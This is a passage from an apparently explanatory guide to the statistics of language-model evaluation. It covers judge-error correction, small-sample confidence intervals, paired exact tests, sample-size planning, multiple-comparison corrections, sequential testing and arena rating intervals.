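The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the estimate worse than no correction at all. Correcting each model with error rates from its own labels gave the right sign, but the estimate was too large and the interval still missed the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model first, and making a weaker claim if the judge is poor or the rates differ.

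These corrections also treat the human labels as the truth, although people disagree too. On the set of summaries, Anand compared the differences in how raters treated systems with the real differences between systems. This ratio was higher for human experts than for language-model judges, and highest for crowd workers. If the claim is about people in general, the human raters are a sample, and the error bar should include the variation between them.

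## Comparisons with few questions

Evaluations of specialised skills are often small, because experts have to write and check every question. A set from AIME, a school mathematics competition, has only 15 problems. FrontierMath has about 300 research-level problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. With so few questions, the usual 95% interval can be badly wrong even if the analyst has handled pairing and clustering correctly.

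### What the normal approximation assumes

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate relies on the *normal approximation*. It assumes that the average score would follow a bell curve if someone repeated the evaluation many times, and that the standard error calculated from the data is close to the true one. Both assumptions are reasonable with many independent items. With few items, a bell curve can fit poorly because it is symmetrical and has no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A few right-or-wrong scores can also give a very poor estimate of the standard error.

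If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. If it answers 17, 18 or 19 correctly, the interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question AIME set.

The bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero when all 20 answers are right, because every resample contains 20 right answers. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution doesn't widen the interval, since any multiple of zero is zero.

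Perfect scores are common when the true accuracy is high. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets a perfect score 13% of the time.

### Few discordant items

In a paired comparison of right-or-wrong scores, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can favour either model, so a large evaluation can still contain very little evidence about which is better. Kotawala reports that the third and fourth models in the MMLU-Pro ranking answered the same 12,032 questions, but their results differed on only 52. One model was right on 32 of these and the other on 20. The basic McNemar test gives p = 0.096 and the exact version gives p = 0.126.

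With even fewer discordant items, the approximation can make weak evidence look significant. If model A alone solves four of 1,000 items and model B alone solves none, the gap is 2.0 paired standard errors, with p = 0.045. But the exact p-value is 0.125, because four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The exact p-value is 0.06 for five discordant items in one direction and 0.03 for six. An exact two-sided test therefore needs at least six discordant items to reach the 5% level, however many items the models answered.

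### How often the usual intervals miss

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating 80,000 small evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For every set, they calculated several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true accuracy.

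With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also missed it too often. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, both explained below, contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian interval designed for clusters had the right coverage on small question sets. The test was demanding because the simulated scores had an average intra-cluster correlation of about 0.6, whereas Miller's results for three real evaluations imply roughly 0.1 to 0.5. In simulations of two models answering the same questions, every non-Bayesian interval for the gap between the models contained the true gap much less often than intended on small sets.

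### The Wilson interval for one model's score

The ordinary interval uses the standard error at the observed score. The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, instead considers every possible true accuracy $p$ and uses the standard error that would apply if that value were correct. It keeps each $p$ that is within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

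Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{n\hat{p} + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + 0.96}}{n + 3.84}$$

The interval never extends below 0 or above 100%. For a perfect score of $n$ out of $n$, its lower end is $n/(n + 3.84)$. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when models step in to protect someone, reports a lower end of 88.6% for 30 out of 30. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, reports 97.9% for 180 out of 180.

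The table compares the Wilson interval with three others for a set of 20 questions:

| Method | 18 right | 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes a simpler approximation to the Wilson interval: add two right answers and two wrong ones to the data, then use the ordinary formula.

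The Wilson interval still assumes independent scores. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, ran repeated trials with the same prompt and game. Its cluster bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as its Wilson intervals. *Not the Same Protector* used a single scenario and warns that its intervals give no information about how the models would behave in other scenarios.

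### Exact tests for a paired gap

Suppose two models answer 30 questions. A alone solves eight and B alone solves two, a gap of 20 points. The chance of eight or more heads in ten fair coin tosses is 56/1,024. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in B's favour gives p = 0.109 for the exact McNemar test. Other methods give smaller values:

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by its paired standard error | 0.043 |
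| Basic McNemar test | 0.058 |
| McNemar mid-p test | 0.065 |
| Exact McNemar test | 0.109 |

The exact test is conservative because its possible p-values are far apart. With ten discordant items, a split of 9 to 1 gives 0.021 and a split of 8 to 2 gives 0.109, with nothing in between, so a nominal 5% threshold is effectively 2.1%. The *mid-p* test reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed split. In Arawjo's simulations of 20 to 100 items, the exact test had an average false-positive rate of 1.0% and detected 28% of real differences, while mid-p had a rate of 1.9% and detected 33%.

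These tests give a p-value but no interval. The *Bonett–Price interval* supplies one by applying the usual paired formula after adding one to each discordant count and two to the total. In the 30-question example, it runs from −1.4 to 38.9 points and includes zero, while the ordinary paired interval runs from 0.6 to 39.4 and just excludes it.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values before any data. Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior* distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% *credible interval*. If the prior and the model of the data are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being inside the interval.

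Bowyer and colleagues give one model's accuracy a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If the model answers $k$ of $n$ questions correctly, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and standard software computes its percentiles directly.

Their method for a paired gap takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of an accuracy for A, an accuracy for B and a correlation between the models, using a prior that favours positive correlations.
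2. For each combination, calculate the probabilities that both models solve an item, only A does, only B does, or neither does.
3. Weight each combination by how likely it makes the four counts in the real data.
4. Resample the combinations in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the gaps between A's accuracy and B's.

The share of resampled combinations in which A is more accurate also estimates the probability that A is better, which a p-value cannot provide.

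The clustered method is similar. Each draw combines an overall accuracy with a number that sets how much accuracy varies between clusters, and is weighted by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every cluster. This method gives an interval for only one model's accuracy, and the paired method assumes independent questions, so an analyst would have to extend these methods to compare two models on the same clustered questions.

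Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals for scores that aren't simple averages, such as F1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely on small question sets.

### Does the advantage depend on the prior?

When a simulation draws the true values from the same prior that the analysis uses, 95% credible intervals have 95% coverage on average by construction. The main simulations used this setup, so their good results for Bayesian intervals are weak evidence of how the intervals perform in real evaluations.

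Bowyer and colleagues ran further simulations with accuracies concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%, but still assumed a uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide on small question sets, though this error shrank quickly with more data. The clustered intervals remained close to ideal. However, these simulations changed only the models' accuracy, not the distribution of how alike questions in a cluster are, so they don't show what happens if the prior is wrong about clustering.

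The original simulations of paired comparisons drew the two models' accuracies independently, so the average gap between them was 33 points. Most comparisons of interest are much closer. When the researchers gave both models the same accuracy, the Bayesian and ordinary paired intervals had very similar coverage. When the gap was 3 or 8 points, the Bayesian interval did better.

Arawjo provides an independent test with data that don't follow Bowyer and colleagues' prior, including some very lopsided patterns of disagreement. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for right-or-wrong scores contained the true value:

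| Items | One score, normal | One score, Wilson | Gap, paired bootstrap | Gap, Bayesian | Gap, Bonett–Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 62.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 76.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

The Bayesian paired interval's advantage over the bootstrap doesn't depend on the prior being right, but a non-Bayesian interval can provide it too. Bonett–Price had worst-case coverage of 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian interval, and is much faster to calculate. Arawjo found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because more data narrow the range of plausible accuracies, so few of the 10,000 draws fall within it. If so, taking more draws should help.

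The normal approximation causes fewer problems when testing only whether two models differ. For equally good models, the paired t-test on right-or-wrong scores had a false-positive rate of 1.9% with 20 items and 4.2% with 100. The approximation also works better for graded scores. With 15 items, paired t-intervals had coverage of 94.9% for continuous scores and 94.2% for ratings from 1 to 5.

### When the approximation is good enough

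Miller considers the normal approximation sufficient for large evaluations and the bootstrap unnecessary when the score is a plain average. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions, but they give no exact cut-off because the number of questions needed depends on the data. They argue that analysts might as well use the more robust methods at every size, since these perform no worse on large sets.

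Kotawala's simulations suggest that 500 items are usually enough for paired tests. All five tests kept their false-positive rates within 1.1 points of 5%, and the simulation's standard error was about 0.6 points, so none of the rates clearly differed from 5%. The simulations used accuracies of 50% to 90% and correlations that were either zero or moderate to strong. Even the most similar pair of models in that range would differ on more than 40 of 500 items, so the result doesn't apply to two nearly identical models that differ on only five.

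The choice of test still affected power. In the least favourable setting, the exact test detected about 70% of gaps when it should have detected 80%. The basic McNemar test, mid-p and the bootstrap detected about 74% or 75%.

The evidence for Miller's view of the bootstrap is stronger on small sets than on large ones. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, though this may be too cautious for sets close to that size. On samples from real benchmark results, the paired bootstrap's coverage was 83.0% with 15 items but 95.5% with 100. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation framework, offers BCa, a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew, and describes its coverage as better than the basic version's. But Arawjo found that BCa had worse coverage for paired right-or-wrong scores, averaging 73% compared with 78% for the basic version.

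### What evalstats recommends

Arawjo built these findings into *evalstats*, a Python library that chooses a method from the type of data and the design. For 15 to 100 items, the defaults are:

| Scores | Interval for one model | Interval for a paired gap | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, with fixed limits | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
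| Ratings such as 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

A *logit-t* interval is a t-interval calculated on the logit scale, which has no limits, and then converted back, so it can't extend past the lowest or highest possible score. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same model.

When a language model judges the answers, evalstats combines its scores with human labels using prediction-powered inference. The library reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per model, and it also requires at least 50 judge-scored items. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model. Researchers should adjust the judge's instructions using separate data, because a judge tuned on the labelled items will appear more accurate than it is.

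Arawjo recommends this correction no matter how closely the judge's ratings agree with people's. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that even a small systematic bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's ratings have little random error.

Trained raters scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). But when Arawjo averaged the scores of six language-model judges, whose agreement with the raters was 0.66, the difference between topics was significant (p = 0.0002). After the judges' scores were corrected with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant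 difference 5% of the time.

This correction can also produce a zero error bar. If a judge matches all 30 human labels, its estimated error is zero, and the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels for each model, with the judge slightly too high on one and slightly too low on the other, and disclosing the addition.

### Three training runs

Samples are also small when researchers compare two training methods by repeating each with a few random *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Du trained both versions of each model with the same three seeds and tested the three paired differences with a sign-flip permutation test.

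Three differences have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. When all three differences favour the new method, only that pattern and the one with every sign reversed give an average at least as far from zero. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, and a larger improvement would not lower it. Du reports some values of 0.24 because the software sampled patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

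Du calls an improvement significant only if p is below 0.05 and a BCa bootstrap interval is entirely above zero. With three seeds, no result can meet both conditions. Du presents this as a deliberate safeguard against overclaiming, but it means the rule cannot distinguish a real improvement from noise. The "no improvement" comparisons also did not test whether the rule avoids false positives, because they trained identical models with identical seeds and so always gave a difference of exactly zero.

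The bootstrap interval, by contrast, excludes zero too often when there are only three questions. If all three differences have the same sign, the average of every resample has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. Two equally good methods produce three differences with the same sign a quarter of the time, so the interval used alone would have a false-positive rate of at least 25%.

The rule needs at least six seeds, although Du suggests that it can detect moderate improvements with five or more. With five, the p-value can't fall below about 0.06, just as with five clusters. With six, it can reach 2/64, or about 0.03, but only if the new method wins with every seed. A paired t-test can reach significance with three seeds, but its critical value is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which can't be confirmed from three values.

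## Sample size and comparisons among many models

Before an evaluation, researchers can calculate how many items they need to detect a given gap between two models, using the same variances as the error bar. They need more items to compare more than two models, because each extra pair is another chance for a gap to appear significant by luck.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true gap between models A and B is $\delta$. If someone repeated the evaluation many times, the observed gaps would form a bell curve centred on $\delta$, with a standard deviation equal to the paired standard error. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. So for a power of 80%, $\delta$ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance threshold:

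$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.80 \times SE$$

If A answers each item $K_A$ times and B answers it $K_B$ times, the squared standard error is $(d + P_A/K_A + P_B/K_B)/n$. As before, $d$ is the data variance of the gap, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the models' prediction variances. Solving for $n$ gives Miller's sample-size formula:

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,(d + P_A/K_A + P_B/K_B)}{\delta^2}$$

The variances have to come from earlier results in which similar models answered each item several times. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items.

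In the first example, Miller assumes that the scores have no prediction noise, sets $d$ to 1/9 and aims to detect a gap of 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 items, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip described earlier, and the correct figure of 1/12 gives 727 items. Assuming no prediction noise affects the result more than this slip does. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per item, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are 1/6 each and the evaluation needs about 3,630 items. So 1,000 items are too few for many comparisons of this kind.

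In the earlier 1,000-item example, where A scored 78% and B scored 75%, the variance of the paired difference was 0.1491. Detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time would take 1,300 items. The observed gap was significant with 1,000 items, but if the true gap is 3 points, a repeat of the same size has only a 69% chance of detecting it.

Kotawala tested the formula on three real pairs of open models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. Random samples of the recommended size detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time. Samples 20% smaller detected it 69% to 72% of the time, and samples 20% larger detected it 88% or 89% of the time.

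### The smallest gap an evaluation can detect

If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the *minimum detectable difference*:

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d + P_A/K_A + P_B/K_B}{n}}$$

A smaller gap can still come out significant, just less often. A true gap 70% as large does so half the time.

Miller's second example has 198 items, with $d$ = 1/9 and both prediction variances equal to 1/6. Miller reports that increasing the answers per item from one to ten reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, though the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6. With the correct $d$ of 1/12, the gap falls from 12.9 points to 6.8, and no number of repeats can reduce it below 5.7. Getting from 13.2 to 7.5 with one answer per item would take about 610 items, so repeats make sense here only if new items are scarce or expensive.

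For right-or-wrong scores, the variance is close to the share of discordant items when the gap is small. With 1,000 items, the detectable gap is about 2 points if the models' results differ on 5% of items and about 4 points if they differ on 20%. The minimum detectable difference on a benchmark therefore depends on how often the two models' results differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that adding evidence to a video question-answering model's input changed the result on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, while choosing different video frames changed it on more. With equal numbers of questions, a 3.0-point gain from added evidence therefore had stronger statistical support than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection.

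The gap in the formula should be one that would matter in practice, chosen before the results are in. Kotawala also uses observed gaps, but acknowledges that for a single pair of models the resulting sample size adds no information beyond the p-value. It can also be very large. On one benchmark, one model solved 121 questions that the other missed, and the other solved 120 that the first missed. By this formula, detecting the difference would take 2.4 million questions.

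### Allowing for clusters

If items come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage, clustering multiplies the required number of items by the design effect of the paired differences. For a fixed number of items, it multiplies the smallest detectable gap by the square root of the design effect. With ten questions per passage and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,300 items in the example become about 2,470, or 247 passages.

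This assumes that extra questions come with new passages. If the number of clusters stays at $G$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the average difference can't fall below $\rho V/G$, where $V$ is the variance of a single paired difference. With only 100 passages, the detectable gap in the example can't fall below 3.4 points, however many questions each passage has.

Kotawala's results for the fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro show how much this can matter. Detecting their 6.6-point gap would take 433 independent questions, but 13,621 if subjects are clusters. By the same reasoning, even unlimited questions on the existing 14 subjects would leave a detectable gap of about 6.9 points. (As discussed earlier, this correction suits only claims that extend to other subjects.)

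### Half the necessary sample

Kotawala describes a mistake that makes a sample about half as large as it should be. Suppose researchers expect accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' scores. The variance of the paired difference is

$$0.2275 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{0.2275 \times 0.24} = 0.3273$$

so detecting the 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.3273/0.05², or 1,028 items.

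Distinguishing one model's accuracy from a fixed, known value takes 736 items. It is a mistake to multiply this number by 1 − 0.3 to account for pairing when comparing two models, because it allows for the variance of only one model, while the difference between two models' accuracies includes the variance of both. The resulting 515 items give a power of about 51% instead of 80%.

According to Kotawala, three common tools give the figure of 736: a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power, and the R package pwr. This appears to be wrong for at least pwr, whose function for comparing two proportions already includes the factor of two and returns about 1,471 per group. The Python library statsmodels also returns 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the right answer to within a few items. Researchers can check their own calculator by entering 65% and 60% with 80% power.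 If it returns about 736, its results need to be doubled before adjusting for the correlation. Kotawala doesn't claim to have found the mistake in published evaluations.

### Ten models make 45 pairs

Ten models form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 2.25 pairs will come out significant by chance. The probability of at least one false positive is the *family-wise error rate*. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. If every pair of models has the same correlation, the rate is about 63%, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found a rate of 19%, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

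The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 45 pairs a p-value has to be below 0.0011. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related. The stricter threshold takes more items to reach with the same power:

| Models | Pairs | Cutoff for each p-value | Standard errors needed | Items, relative to one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
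| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 2.64 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 3.26 | 2.14 |
| 37 | 666 | 0.000075 | 3.96 | 2.94 |

The last row matches *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests 37 models as stand-ins for human survey respondents. With 100 paired observations, correcting for all 666 pairs of models raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. The number of items needed grows slowly with the number of pairs, increasing by less than 40% from 45 pairs to 666.

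*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. There is no good reason to prefer Bonferroni for testing, though its simpler threshold is useful for planning.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the average share of significant results that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, then calls the $k$ smallest significant. With five invented p-values, the three methods use these cutoffs:

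| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni gives one significant result, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The number of extra items Benjamini–Hochberg requires depends on how many real differences there are. If about half of 45 pairs come out significant, the effective cutoff is about 0.025, which requires only about 20% more items than without correction. However, its standard guarantee covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons that share a model don't necessarily meet those conditions.

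*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models treat combinations of personal attributes, compared corrections for multiple comparisons on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits a first screening of many models or training settings, provided the promising ones are retested. Holm is the appropriate correction for a published claim that one model beats another.

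Software usually reports Holm's results as *adjusted* p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Different comparisons can have the same adjusted value. If the last three p-values are 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, Holm's method multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1, giving 0.060, 0.050 and 0.030. But a comparison can't be significant if one with a smaller p-value isn't, so the method raises the last two values to 0.060. This is why *evalci* reports the same adjusted value, 0.065, for gaps of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points in the Llama 3 table.

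Permutation tests also need enough random shuffles for a result to stay significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With 45 pairs of models and 500 shuffles, the Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to 0.09, so no gap can be significant at the 0.05 level.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison that could have led to a claim, including those the researchers don't report. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems and corrects over all 28 pairs, so that the correction doesn't depend on which systems score highest. Researchers who decide in advance to compare one new model with nine others need to correct for only nine tests. They need 1.66 times as many items as for a single comparison, instead of the 2.14 times needed to correct for all 45 pairs of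 the ten models.

### Testing all the models together

A *repeated-measures analysis of variance* tests in one step whether several models have the same average score. It subtracts each item's average across the models, which removes differences in difficulty between items, then compares the differences between the models' averages with the variation that remains. The ratio is called $F$. With two models, $F$ is the square of the paired t-statistic.

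The repeated-measures test gave Mandujano Reyes a p-value of 0.0005 for the six small models described earlier. The *Friedman test*, which ranks the models within each item instead of using their scores directly, gave almost the same p-value. In simulations with four equal models, the repeated-measures test had a false-positive rate of 5.2%.

A significant $F$ shows that the models are not all equal, but it doesn't show which ones differ or make uncorrected follow-up tests safe. If one model is much worse than nine equal ones, $F$ will nearly always be significant, and the 36 comparisons among the nine will still produce false positives. Mandujano Reyes therefore follows the $F$ test with corrected paired tests. Of the five pairs that were significant before correction, three were still significant after either Bonferroni or Holm. Under a mixed model, one of the three had a p-value of 0.0034,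 just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so even a corrected result can depend on the choice of method.

*Tukey's test* compares all pairs of models. With ten models, a gap must reach 3.16 standard errors to be significant, slightly less than the 3.26 required by Bonferroni. But like the repeated-measures test, the usual form of Tukey's test assumes that the paired differences have the same variance for every pair, which is a poor assumption when some models are closely related. Paired tests with Holm's correction are a safer default for a leaderboard because they use a separate standard error for each pair.

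### Checking results as they arrive

The sample-size formula assumes that researchers fix $n$ in advance and test once. But people often check a leaderboard while the evaluation is running and stop when the ranking looks clear. Each check is another chance for a false positive, and if they stop at one, no later data can overturn it. With five evenly spaced checks, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of about 14%.

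Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times. Even with Holm's correction, 30% of the runs produced at least one false statement about the ranks with exact McNemar tests, and 51% did with paired z-tests. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4%, so correcting for the number of pairs evidently doesn't account for repeated checks.

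An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. One such test uses an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, on each item, stakes a quarter of their current money on A outscoring B. The money grows by 25% when only A solves the item, shrinks by 25% when only B does, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bet is at best fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check after every item and declare A better if the money reaches 20 units.

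The best stake depends on the true gap, which is unknown, so Khosravi and Huo average five bets with stakes from 3% to 50%. In the 1,000-item example, A alone solves 90 items and B alone solves 60, and the average ends at 7.3 units, well short of 20, although a single test at the end gives p = 0.014. On the MMLU-Pro data, Kotawala found that a similar method needed 2.15 times as many items as a single test. If the checks are few and scheduled in advance, using a stricter threshold at each one needs fewer items. For five checks, one standard design raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41.

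To draw conclusions about a whole ranking, Khosravi and Huo list every possible order of the models, including ties. They drop an order once the bets that should lose if that order were true have grown to an average of 20 units, and they report only statements that hold in every remaining order. In the simulation with 200 checks, this method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

The method can also save computing, because a model can drop out once its position is clear. Identifying the top three of 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, since most models were obviously far below them. But in that analysis, a model's true score is its average over the whole benchmark, and the only randomness is in the order of the questions. The saving therefore applies to predicting the final leaderboard, and a claim about new questions would need a wider margin.

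Leaderboards also grow by adding models, which Khosravi and Huo's method doesn't cover. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) controls errors over repeated rounds of evaluation, but it also assumes a fixed set of models and items. Adding a tenth model creates nine new comparisons. A simple safeguard is to give each new model a share of the 5% error rate, such as 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, and to correct its comparisons within that share. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but the thresholds get stricter for each later model.

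### Why one error bar per model is not enough

The noise in the difference between two models' scores depends on which two are compared, so a chart with one error bar per model can mislead readers who use it to compare any pair. In Wang's example of two similar models and a distant baseline, the error bars for each model's difference from the baseline are far too long for comparing the two models with each other.

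In the MMLU-Pro data, for example, the third and fourth models differ on only 52 of 12,032 questions, so the paired standard error of their gap is 0.06 points. The standard error of the gap between the fourth and fifth models is 0.45 points, treating questions as independent. If the fifth model were the baseline, the third and fourth models' gaps from it would both have standard errors of about 0.45 points. Combining these as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.63 points for the gap between the third and fourth models, which is about ten times too large.

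With three models, you can sometimes choose an error bar for each one, including the baseline, so that every pair of bars combines to the right standard error for the difference between those two models. With four, this can be impossible. Suppose the models come from two families of two, and comparisons have little noise within each family but a lot between them. The comparisons within families require all four bars to be short, but two short bars can't combine to the large standard error between families. A table of paired standard errors avoids the problem. Wang suggests checking all the pairs first, since a single typical error bar is good enough if their standard errors are similar.

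### Arena ratings and their intervals

Sites that rank models by public vote have to combine comparisons of many different pairs into one ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known site. A user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them.

The usual method for turning votes into ratings is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a single strength, $R$. On the scale that arenas use, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

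$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 10-point lead from direct votes alone takes about 9,500 votes.

*SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, describes fitting the models' strengths as a logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all the others. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Unlike the running Elo ratings used in chess, these estimates don't depend on the order of the votes.

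*SciArena* gets its intervals from a bootstrap, refitting the ratings to 100 random resamples of the votes. Arena (formerly LMArena), the company behind Chatbot Arena, has replaced the bootstrap with a formula that estimates each rating's variance directly. According to the company's announcement of its ranking software, this and other changes made the calculation more than 30 times faster. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the rating, so a variance of 10 would give 6.2 points each way.

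Since November 2025, Arena has also shown a "rank spread" for each model. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. Two models therefore count as clearly different only if their intervals don't overlap. For independent ratings with equal standard errors, that requires p < 0.0056, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for nine comparisons. On a leaderboard of 45 models, placing one model involves 44 comparisons, so the rank spread can be too narrow.

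Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, recalculated rank intervals for 45 models from Arena's public votes, applying Holm's correction to each model's comparisons. The new intervals matched Arena's for about half of the models and were wider for nearly all the rest, usually by a few places. GPT-4.1's interval widened from 10th–19th to 9th–20th. The 95% guarantee applies to each model's interval separately, not to all 45 at once or to a model chosen because it ranked first.

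Bootstrap rank intervals, which come from resampling the votes and recording each model's rank, are less reliable when models are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, they covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. If five models are equally good, any rank from first to fifth is correct for each of them, but the resamples tend to repeat the order that chance produced in the original data. *SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, uses these intervals and finds that it can't distinguish any two neighbours in its ranking. That conclusion is probably safe, because the likely error is intervals that are too narrow, which would make neighbours look more distinct.

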